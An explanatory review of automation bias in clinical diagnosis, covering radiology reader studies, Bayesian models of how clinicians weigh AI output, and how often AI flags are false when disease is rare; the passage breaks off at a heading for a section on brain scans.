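# Automation bias and diagnostic error when clinicians read with AI decision support

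## How computer aids enter a diagnosis and how they can be wrong

Diagnostic decision support is software that gives a clinician a finding, a score, a category or a suggested diagnosis for a particular patient. Radiologists have worked with it for about 30 years, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies. In the older systems, engineers manually specified which shapes, sizes and textures counted as suspicious. Current systems learn such features from large collections of images. Other programs interpret heart tracings, suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms, or answer a doctor's question in prose.

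Clinicians have good reason to want help with diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), cites an estimate that about 5% of adult outpatients in the United States, some 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error each year. But the software is also sometimes wrong, and the clinician who interprets the image or case (the reader) has to decide how much weight to give its output. A reader who gives it too much weight and neglects the evidence against it shows automation bias.

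Software can be wrong in two basic ways: it can mark a healthy spot as suspicious, or it can leave a cancer unmarked. A commercial AI system made both errors on one mammogram in a French study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Radiologists in the study read images on which a first reader, either a colleague or the AI, had already drawn boxes around suspicious spots. On this mammogram, the AI had drawn a box in the right breast, where there was no cancer, and had missed a cancer in the left. The radiologist could confirm the box, dismiss it, or add another. Confirming it would have sent the woman for tests on a healthy breast. The radiologist could also have taken the lack of a box in the left breast as a sign that there was nothing to find, and searched it less carefully than without the software, but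 found the cancer there.

Sossavi and colleagues scored each breast separately. This matters because a study that scored whole patients could have counted the AI's alarm as correct, since the woman did have cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes a similar problem among women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Eighteen of them had cancers found within a year of a normal screening result. The AI had marked the cancer in three, marked a different part of the breast in seven, and given the other eight a low score.

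### What the reader sees, and when

Marks on an image are one form of output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls software that produces them computer-assisted detection. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) defines this as software meant to direct the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may show something abnormal. Many tools also give a number, such as the score from 1 to 100 that the mammography system in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* assigns to each suspicious region.

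Diagnostic aids outside imaging take more varied forms. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020), in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, describe a hospital system that monitors pharmacy, laboratory and radiology records, adds up points towards a diagnosis of pneumonia or heart failure, and alerts staff if a patient reaches the threshold but has not had the right treatment in time. They also describe DXplain, a program that takes a patient's signs, symptoms and test results and returns a list of possible diagnoses, with the most probable first. Language models produce free text, which can contain a diagnosis, an argument for it and a treatment recommendation in the same paragraph.

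A blood analyser gives the doctor a measurement to interpret, but these tools, as Sánchez points out, supply the interpretation itself. Some of their errors are harder to notice than others. The reader can see a false mark and check the area under it, but when the tool misses a finding, there is no mark to check. A ranked list may omit the right diagnosis or put it ninth, and a language model may support a plausible diagnosis with invented facts, which *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, calls confabulations.

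The moment at which the output appears is a separate design choice. There are four common arrangements:

- The reader looks at the output first and at the patient's data afterwards. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, the researchers told radiologists to examine the AI's marks before opening the original brain scans. A diagnosis program for general practice that Hall and colleagues describe works in a similar way: it offers suggestions as soon as the doctor enters the reason for the visit.
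- The output is on the screen during the reading (concurrent reading).
- The reader forms an opinion unaided, then sees the output and may revise (second reading).
- The software only re-orders the queue. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, the program flagged scans with a suspected aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, and moved them to the top of the worklist.

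A scan's place in the queue also gives the radiologist information, though re-ordering looks like the mildest of these aids. A radiologist who knows how the queue works knows that the program found nothing urgent in the scans at the bottom.

### Right and wrong, counted

When a reader forms an opinion before seeing the aid's output, the output's effect depends on whether the reader and the aid are right. If both are right, the output can add little beyond confidence. If only the aid is right, the output can lead the reader to correct the diagnosis. If only the reader is right, it can lead the reader to change a correct answer to a wrong one, which is called a harmful reversal. If both are wrong, the output may reinforce the reader's mistake, although two different wrong answers might also prompt a second look.

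Researchers measure two of these situations as rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often readers who were initially wrong adopted the aid's answer when the aid was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often readers who were initially right kept their answer when the aid was wrong. An ideal reader would score 100% on both.

Many experiments never record the reader's own first opinion, so we can only compare what the reader was shown with what the reader finally decided. This is true of the 1,760 readings in the French study, which pool AI and human first readers. The first reader was wrong in 446 readings, and the second reader corrected 213 of these errors and let 233 stand. In the other 1,314, the first reader was right, but the second reader made 68 errors, adding 55 false alarms and dismissing 13 cancers that the first reader had marked. The first reader's opinion did not cause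 all 233 of the uncorrected errors, because some of the radiologists would have made the same error alone, and the table cannot show how many.

Sensitivity is the percentage of diseased cases that an aid or a reader calls diseased, and specificity is the percentage of healthy cases they call healthy. In the French study, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%. The radiologists who read first averaged 84.3% sensitivity and 84.5% specificity.

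The AI's sensitivity and specificity depend on a decision threshold. The software calculates a degree of suspicion, and somebody chooses the level above which it will show a mark. A lower threshold catches more cancers but produces more false positives (reports of disease that is absent), while a higher one produces more false negatives (failures to report disease that is present). Sossavi and colleagues chose a threshold that matched the AI's sensitivity to the radiologists' average, and at that setting its specificity was 13 percentage points lower than theirs. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* gave the same radiologists two versions of a chest X-ray aid, one tuned for sensitivity and the other for specificity.

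The chance that a particular mark is correct is a separate measure from these two percentages, called the positive predictive value. It is the share of positive calls that are true, and it falls as the disease becomes rarer. The table applies the French AI's two rates to 10,000 screening cases, of which 0.6% have cancer. Sossavi and colleagues used that proportion to approximate ordinary screening.

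| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid marks the case | 50 | 2,833 | 2,883 |
| Aid marks nothing | 10 | 7,107 | 7,117 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only 50 of the 2,883 marked cases have cancer, a positive predictive value of 1.7%. If a fifth of all cases had cancer, the same aid at the same threshold would have a positive predictive value of 42%. In the second row, about one in 700 unmarked cases is a cancer, so a reader who relaxes when the aid marks nothing will rarely miss a cancer as a result.

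### Names for the reader's mistakes

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician takes a wrong action because the aid advised it, such as recalling a woman for more tests because the aid wrongly marked an area in her right breast. *Black Box Warning* gives the example of a doctor who follows a language model's advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient with a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem because the aid did not point it out.

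Anchoring and premature closure are older terms for reasoning errors that can occur without a computer. Anchoring means adjusting too little from the first opinion or value one encounters. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before adequately considering the alternatives. Sánchez lists both among the characteristic errors of unaided clinicians.

Commission error, premature closure and anchoring overlap in practice. Suppose a program ranks pneumonia first for a breathless patient who in fact has a clot in the lung, and the doctor treats the pneumonia and orders no further tests. This is both a commission error and premature closure, and it may also be anchoring. An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time. If the doctor would have given less weight to the same suggestion from an equally reliable colleague, part of the explanation is that it came from a machine.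 If the suggestion does less damage when it comes after the doctor's own assessment, its timing is part of the explanation. Premature closure concerns the search for a diagnosis, and the evidence for it is the tests and alternatives that the doctor did not pursue.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. The phrase had appeared in print by 1996, in the full title of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues wrote at a NASA research centre. *Automation bias*, a later study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributed the pilots' errors to using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

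The clearest early demonstration of automation bias comes from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and responded to points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

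Despite the new errors, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. When asked, they put the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%, so a mistaken belief that it was nearly perfect doesn't seem to explain why they followed it.

Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), brought this research together with the medical evidence. Her systematic review screened 13,821 papers and kept 74 studies, most of them from healthcare and aviation. Few had set out to measure automation bias, and most reported it as a by-product of another question. Four healthcare studies were similar enough to combine. Participants in these studies made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 with wrong computer advice and 172 times out of 407 without it. Goddard estimated from the pooled results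 that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

That estimate is useful mainly because it has a comparison group. The cases were hard, and people got about 42% of them wrong without advice, so counting only the errors made after bad advice would have greatly exaggerated the harm. But the estimate comes from a narrow range of tasks. In three of the four studies, people read electrocardiograms, and in the fourth, nurses checked computer-generated or handwritten drug orders for mistakes, which is quite different from diagnosis.

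Goddard also found four studies that recorded participants' answers before and after they consulted a system. Participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, which used two diagnostic programs, doctors also corrected a wrong answer in 12% of cases, so their accuracy improved overall. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, then saw advice that was correct 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, although they changed a correct prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases.

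The opposite failure is under-reliance, the rejection of good advice. Goddard calls the resulting mistakes errors of dismissal and notes that clinicians routinely disable or ignore the alarms on monitoring devices. When she wrote, researchers had studied under-reliance far more than over-reliance. The 13 dismissed cancers in the French study are examples. A randomised trial that Sánchez reviews may be another. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have discounted good answers, or they may have asked poor questions. Warning readers to distrust the machine is not enough, because those who become more sceptical of all its advice will reject more of the good advice along with the bad.

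### How a reader study works

Most of the evidence on how wrong output changes a diagnosis comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret stored cases whose true diagnosis the researchers know. The FDA accepts these studies partly because a trial in ordinary practice may need too many patients when the disease is rare. Based on the table above, 10,000 screening cases would contain about ten cancers that the aid missed.

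In the usual design, the same readers interpret the same cases with and without the aid, so that differences in reader skill or case difficulty do not distort the comparison. The design is called fully crossed if every reader interprets every case. Readers might remember a case from the first time, so researchers leave a gap, called the washout period, which is often at least a month according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. They also vary whether the aided or unaided reading comes first. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, each reader interpreted half the cases with AI and half without, then swapped after a month. In the chest X-ray study mentioned earlier, the radiologists instead read each case unaided and then re-read it with the aid in the same session. This directly shows which readers changed their minds, but a second look might change some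 answers even without the aid.

The set of cases is usually enriched, meaning it has far more disease, or far more errors by the aid, than ordinary practice. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 and marked something harmless in another 14, so it was wrong in nearly half. Without enrichment, the ten readers would hardly ever encounter the AI errors under study. Because all ten read without AI first, any effect of seeing the cases a second time is mixed in with the effect of the AI.

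Enrichment can also change readers' behaviour. People who notice that an aid is often wrong may start to ignore it, and people who expect a lot of cancer may report more of it. The lung researchers told their readers that the set contained extra cancers but not how many. The aneurysm researchers began by showing their readers five examples in which the AI was right, to build trust, which probably made them less likely to ignore it.

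The total number of harmful reversals in a reader study is a poor guide to how many would occur in a clinic, because the researchers decided how many wrong outputs to include. The rate of reversals per wrong output is a better guide, but it may also differ in a clinic where the aid errs once in a hundred cases and readers have stopped expecting errors.

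## How readers weigh a machine's opinion against their own

A sensible reader will usually follow an aid that is usually right, and will therefore sometimes make a mistake when the aid is wrong. The reader is biased only if they gave the output more weight than it deserved.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the standard. It is simplest in terms of odds (a 10% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 9):

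*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the reader's estimate of the odds of disease before seeing the aid's output, and the posterior odds are what that estimate should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the new evidence, is the probability of that output if the patient has the disease divided by its probability if the patient does not.

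Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and puts the chance of a tumour at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity then marks the image. The aid marks 90% of diseased cases and 10% of healthy ones, so a mark has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the radiologist's odds by 9 gives even odds, so the radiologist should now put the chance at 50%.

That answer is correct only if the aid's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, which is unlikely when both are reading the same image. The radiologist's 10% may rest on a faint shadow behind a rib that the aid is also reacting to. If the aid marks 90% of such shadows that are tumours and 45% of those that are harmless, the likelihood ratio for its mark is only 2. The posterior odds are then 2 to 9, or about 18%, so a radiologist who goes to 50% has counted the shadow twice.

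Double counting can also move a reader's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease and the aid puts this patient's probability at 30%. If nothing else is known about the patient, that 30% is evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a conspicuous white patch and estimated the probability at 50%. If the aid usually gives 70% or more when a patch like that is real disease, 30% is a reason to doubt that this one is. The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate, but one who treats the aid's output as independent evidence will raise it.

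### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far radiologists depart from this standard. They recruited 227 professionals, most through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals and 33 through a Vietnamese hospital group. The cases were chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford.

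The radiologists worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with AI predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that uses only the image and gives a probability for each medical condition. For each finding, the radiologist set a probability on a slider and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a patch of lung where something has replaced the air) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

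Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists from another hospital read every case with its history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, which could be wrong. Several other ways of defining the right answer gave similar results.

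Since memory and second looks can distort the comparison of aided with unaided readings, Agarwal and colleagues used three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 15 different patients in each condition and never met the same patient twice.
- The 33 in Vietnam read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then the same 50 with it.

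All of them first studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, along with figures on its performance.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided opinion with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Clinical history did help, bringing their probabilities about 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

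Seeing the AI's prediction did not change radiologists' accuracy on average, but it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Accuracy rose when the predicted chance of disease was near zero and fell when it was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure became more accurate, while those who had been confident that nothing was there became less accurate. A reader who understood the AI correctly and followed Bayes' rule would not have lost accuracy on average in any of these groups, because such a reader gives uninformative output no weight.

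### Too little weight, and still misled

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule to 11,420 pairs of readings, in which the same radiologist had judged the same case with and without AI. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and each part can then have its own weight:

*log odds with AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output + d × log odds without AI*

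For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the reader has already seen. The researchers call it automation bias when *b* is larger than *d*, and automation neglect when *b* is smaller.

Radiologists neglected the AI's evidence, giving it about a quarter of its proper weight in the best-fitting model (*b* = 0.26) while giving their own evidence nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88). That model also assumes that they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Models in which readers allowed for the overlap fitted much worse, and they also showed readers giving the AI much less weight than their own opinion.

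These two mistakes can cancel out. With the estimated weights, the radiologist who started at 10% moves to about 20% after the aid marks the image. That is far below the correct 50% if the aid's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. If the radiologist and the aid are both reacting to the same shadow, the estimate happens to be close to the correct 18%.

But giving the AI little weight only shrinks an adjustment in the wrong direction; it doesn't correct it. The radiologist at 50% whose aid gives a lukewarm 30% ends at about 59%, when the estimate should have gone down. Readers can therefore underuse an aid on average and still be misled by it in particular cases.

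Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how treating the AI as independent would affect the reader, then checked how accuracy had changed. The table's last column shows the change in the average distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict.

| If the reader treats the AI's evidence as independent, it pushes | Share of readings | Observed effect of showing the AI |
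|---|---|---|
| the right way, and no further than it should | 25.1% | 9.5 percentage points closer |
| the right way, but harder than it should | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

The gains in the first row almost exactly offset the losses in the other two, which accounts for the flat average.

The evidence that showing radiologists the AI's output helped in some cases and hurt in others comes directly from random assignment. The evidence for the explanation is weaker because it depends on a fitted model that the researchers had not specified in advance, and on the assumption that radiologists' stated probabilities capture everything relevant they saw in the image. The weights are also averages. Individual radiologists varied, and 48% became more accurate with AI.

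The shape of the model is also in some doubt, because it implies that a given output shifts people's probabilities most when they are near 50% and least when they are almost sure. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found roughly the reverse in a non-medical task with 377 US residents. Participants judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their judgement. Across about 60,000 judgements, they moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved most when it contradicted a strong opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

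These judgements fitted better with a simpler rule, under which people move part of the way to the nearest belief compatible with the recommendation. Someone who puts the chance of "over 21" at 80% already agrees with "More likely Over 21" and does not move, while someone at 5% moves part of the way to 50%. The pattern was the same when the researchers told participants how accurate the AI was. If radiologists respond to a bare mark on an image in the same way, a wrong mark will move a confident and correct reader further than a hesitant one. Neither experiment tested this, since these participants were lay people responding to a phrase and the radiologists in the other experiment saw numbers.

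The weight radiologists give to an AI's opinion can also change as they use it. The radiologists in the experiment were new to their AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted nearly all. Agreement rates alone can't show whether the radiologists had learned that the software was good, whether the software or the cases had changed, or whether the radiologists had stopped checking.

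### Is it bias if the advice was wrong?

In many experiments on automation bias, researchers give clinicians wrong advice, observe that their accuracy falls, and conclude that the clinicians trusted the machine too much. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026), replying to a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors received wrong AI advice, object to that inference because wrong information misleads people whoever supplies it. A drop in accuracy after bad advice shows that the doctors used the advice, but not that they used it because it came from a machine or gave it more weight than they should have.

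A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a radiologist correctly judges that each of 1,000 patients has a 30% chance of disease, and that missing disease is as bad as raising a false alarm. Without help, the radiologist does best by calling every patient healthy, which is right for 700 of them. Now add an independent aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The chance of disease rises to 79% if the aid marks a case and falls below 5% if it doesn't, so a radiologist who applies Bayes' rule perfectly follows the aid in every case and is right for 900 patients.

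The aid is wrong in the other 100 cases, where it misses disease in 30 people and flags 70 healthy people. The unaided radiologist would have got those 70 right, so following the aid lowers accuracy in these 100 cases from 70% to zero, even though the reader made no error of reasoning. An experimenter who looked only at these cases would see great harm from following the aid.

The choice of cases also matters. When researchers tell readers that an aid is accurate but make it wrong in half the cases, as enriched test sets require, readers may be giving it as much weight as those instructions justified.

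A missed cancer harms the patient even if the radiologist's trust in the aid was reasonable. But if readers trust a good aid to the right degree, the way to reduce harm is to improve the aid or change which cases it handles, rather than to make readers more sceptical.

Researchers can test for automation bias in two ways. They can give people identical advice, labelled as human for some and machine for others, or they can compare the weight people give an aid with the weight its accuracy justifies. Skitka's flight simulation showed automation bias by the second test, because students followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew were always accurate. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI too little weight on average, so they did not show automation bias by this test.

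### The same advice with a different label

Few medical experiments have varied whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, lists only a handful of studies that compared people's acceptance of AI and human advice. It also lists thirteen studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice, which often found that the incorrect advice lowered performance.

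*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison. In the experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each received eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but about half the doctors were told that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. For each doctor, six suggestions were correct and two were wrong.

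Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy under both labels. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% resisted it both times. For the other doctors, the figures were 42% and 17%.

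The radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. A survey of doctors' trust in AI could therefore mislead readers about how doctors will behave when they use it.

This result favours Zwaan and colleagues, because the advice caused the harm and its supposed source hardly mattered. But it isn't conclusive. Each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. The experiment also had no group without advice, so the suggestions may not have caused all the errors on those cases.

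Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) repeated their earlier comparison with only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The 222 physicians were somewhat more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, by about 3% for radiologists and 4% for the others, but only the combined analysis was statistically significant. Perhaps doctors had become more willing to accept a machine's opinion, but the experiment included no wrong advice, so it can't show whether they accepted it too readily.

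Lay people seem, if anything, slightly more careful with a machine's advice than with a person's. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 46 participants who looked at X-rays of limbs and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice labelled AI than to advice supposedly from other participants in the first experiment, and 47 milliseconds longer than to advice supposedly from trained radiologists in the second.

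The adviser's label barely affected people's answers. In the first experiment, people agreed with 82% of correct advice and 26% of incorrect advice, and the label had no detectable effect on agreement. In the second, they accepted correct advice about unbroken bones slightly more often from radiologists (92%) than from the AI (88%). The researchers also estimated that people needed less evidence to agree with advice than to disagree with it, whoever the adviser was. This preference for agreeing was between 5 and 30 times as large as the extra caution towards the AI.

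*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) comes closer to the second test, because its AI's output deserved no weight. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 invented patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as highly or poorly sensitive to a drug, but in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The doctors learned each outcome immediately after their decision.

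The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients in the "highly sensitive" group and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. They could have noticed that the classification was worthless but did not, perhaps partly because they treated fewer of the patients they expected the drug to fail, and so saw fewer of them recover.

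The doctors relied too much on the AI's labels, although they were making treatment decisions, not diagnoses. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet volunteers, without presenting the patient labels as an AI's. People may therefore make this mistake with any authoritative label.

Together, these experiments give little reason to think that clinicians defer to a machine because it is a machine, though they do show that advice in general strongly influences clinicians. A machine may still have more influence than a colleague because of when and how often its advice arrives. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after they have looked at the case themselves. Software can show them a suggestion before they look, in every case.

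### When to combine the two opinions

If readers are bad at combining an AI's opinion with their own, it may be better not to ask them to do so. Zwaan and colleagues propose four ways of working. The choice depends on whether the human or the AI is more accurate at the task and on whether the two make different errors.

Under Bayes' rule, the weight a clinician should give the AI's opinion depends on how accurate each of them is and how far their errors overlap. If one makes all the other's mistakes and more, its opinion adds nothing, and the more accurate one may as well read alone, whether that is the human or the AI. When their errors differ, each can catch some of the other's. The more accurate one should then get more weight, with the other as a check, provided that whoever makes the final decision can tell which to believe.

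In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model the effect of an aid mathematically as the value of what it adds to the human's knowledge, minus a penalty for the human's mistakes in using it. An informative aid can therefore still make decisions worse if the penalty is larger than the value, which would be impossible with a perfectly rational reader.

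In their model, as in the radiology experiment, people treat overlapping evidence as independent. The result then depends on the size of the overlap:

- With little overlap, even this imperfect reader benefits from the aid.
- With a moderate overlap, a weak aid makes the reader worse and a sufficiently strong one makes the reader better.
- With a large overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement. The human should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

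When there is little overlap and the AI is very capable, the AI alone eventually outperforms the pair, because the AI improves while the human keeps making mistakes in combining the evidence. The model rests on the strong assumption that people never learn to use the aid better.

An accurate aid that relies on the same evidence as the radiologist may be less useful than a mediocre one that draws on different evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease, where neither the doctor's findings nor the AI's would justify treatment alone, but the two together would if they were independent. If 1% of patients have the disease and each source's findings have a likelihood ratio of 10, either source alone raises the probability of disease to about 9%, and both together raise it to about 50%.

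Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded that cases should mostly go to either the AI or a radiologist working without it. For airspace opacity, they used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's output should read it. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per case and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost of a miss rose, the share of cases that needed a radiologist levelled off at 51%, and in most of those the radiologist did best without seeing the AI's prediction.

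An August 2026 essay in JAMA, which Medical Economics reported, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so human correction is likely to make its results worse. This argument depends largely on the AI being consistently better. In the radiology experiment, the AI was better than most radiologists overall, but humans did better on cases where its own prediction was uncertain.

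The argument for separating radiologists from the AI also depends on radiologists still making the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation for an ideal Bayesian radiologist. Even when a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI still handled 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would have made the same decision and the time was worth saving. But seeing the AI's prediction was never a disadvantage for this radiologist, and many more cases went to the radiologist and the AI together.

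## False positives: when the tool flags something harmless

A false mark on an image harms a patient only through a series of steps, and the reader can stop at any of them. Suppose a program that searches brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst) marks a harmless bend in an artery. The mark draws the radiologist's attention to a spot they would otherwise have passed over. A bend can look a little like a bulge, and a radiologist looking for a reason for the mark may see one. Once an aneurysm seems possible, the radiologist is uncomfortable doing nothing and recommends another scan, or an angiogram, in which a doctor threads a catheter into the arteries and injects dye. The patient then worries about the result and faces the risks of the procedure.

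Radiologists can dismiss many false marks easily. Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, ran commercial software on chest X-rays from 1,506 patients at a German hospital. It marked nipple shadows and catheters as lung nodules, and the joint surfaces of the shoulder as fractures. Other marks were harder to dismiss, such as a blood vessel seen end-on, which looks round and solid like a nodule. Overall, the software reported 1.7 times as many findings as the radiologists accepted after specialists had reviewed the disagreements.

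The software and unaided radiologists also raise different false alarms. On three-dimensional mammograms, the AI's were mostly harmless calcium deposits, while the radiologists' were mostly masses, according to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*. An aid can therefore lead readers into new mistakes as well as reinforce their old ones.

In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 hospital staff before AI chest X-ray software arrived and 14 of them again at least five months later. A radiologist in Glasgow said the software sometimes over-called abnormalities in young people's hila, where the vessels and airways enter the lungs. The radiologist would have called those X-rays normal without the AI, but instead asked a colleague for a second opinion. Another radiologist reported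 seeing doctors who read few chest X-rays order CT scans based on the software's report, without looking at the image for long enough themselves.

### Why most flags are false when disease is rare

How often this chain starts depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose 2% of patients have it, and a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 scans, 20 show the disease and the tool flags 18 of them. It also flags 10% of the 980 healthy scans, which is 98. Only 18 of the 116 flags are true, a positive predictive value of about 16%. The table shows results for the same tool in patient groups with different disease rates.

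| Diseased patients per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Improving the tool's sensitivity barely raises its positive predictive value. At 2% prevalence, that value would be only 17% even if the tool caught all 20 diseased patients. Specificity matters far more because nearly everyone is healthy. The tool would need a specificity of about 98% for half its flags to be correct.

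A hospital can buy a tool that works as advertised and still find that most of its alarms are false. In *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting*, Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues (2024) describe an emergency department that installed software to detect a blocked main artery in the brain, a cause of severe stroke. Over four weeks, 48 patients had the relevant scan and two had a blockage. The software detected both, and its specificity was 92%, but two in three of its flags were false. The manufacturer had reported a positive predictive value of 95% to 98%, from groups in which about half the patients had a blockage. The radiologists thought the software was inaccurate, and the hospital stopped using it. The hospital's figures are very uncertain because they include only two true cases, but most flags would also be false in a larger sample with the same accuracy and the same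 proportion of blockages.

Olivé-Gadea, Mayol and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of pre-test probability on AI-LVO detection*, calculated the effect for eight commercial programs that detect the same kind of blockage, using data on 87 groups of patients from published studies. Where stroke specialists already strongly suspected a blockage, a median of 84% of patients had one, and between 1 in 142 and 1 in 43 flags would be false. Among patients with any suspected stroke, the median was 14% to 19%, and between one in six and just over half of the flags would be false.

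Low prevalence affects human readers too, but they sometimes do much better than the software. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three AI programs produced between 0.065 and 0.147 false positives per examination, compared with 0.002 for the human first readers. But Hall (2025) reported on a breast-screening study of nearly 55,000 women in which recalls started by the AI had a positive predictive value 85% higher than those started by one of the two radiologists.

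Readers should still take a flag seriously. In the example with 2% prevalence, a flag raises the chance of disease from 2% to 16%. At 16%, a cheap and safe further test may well be worth doing, but a risky one may not be.

### Nine readers and twenty brain scans

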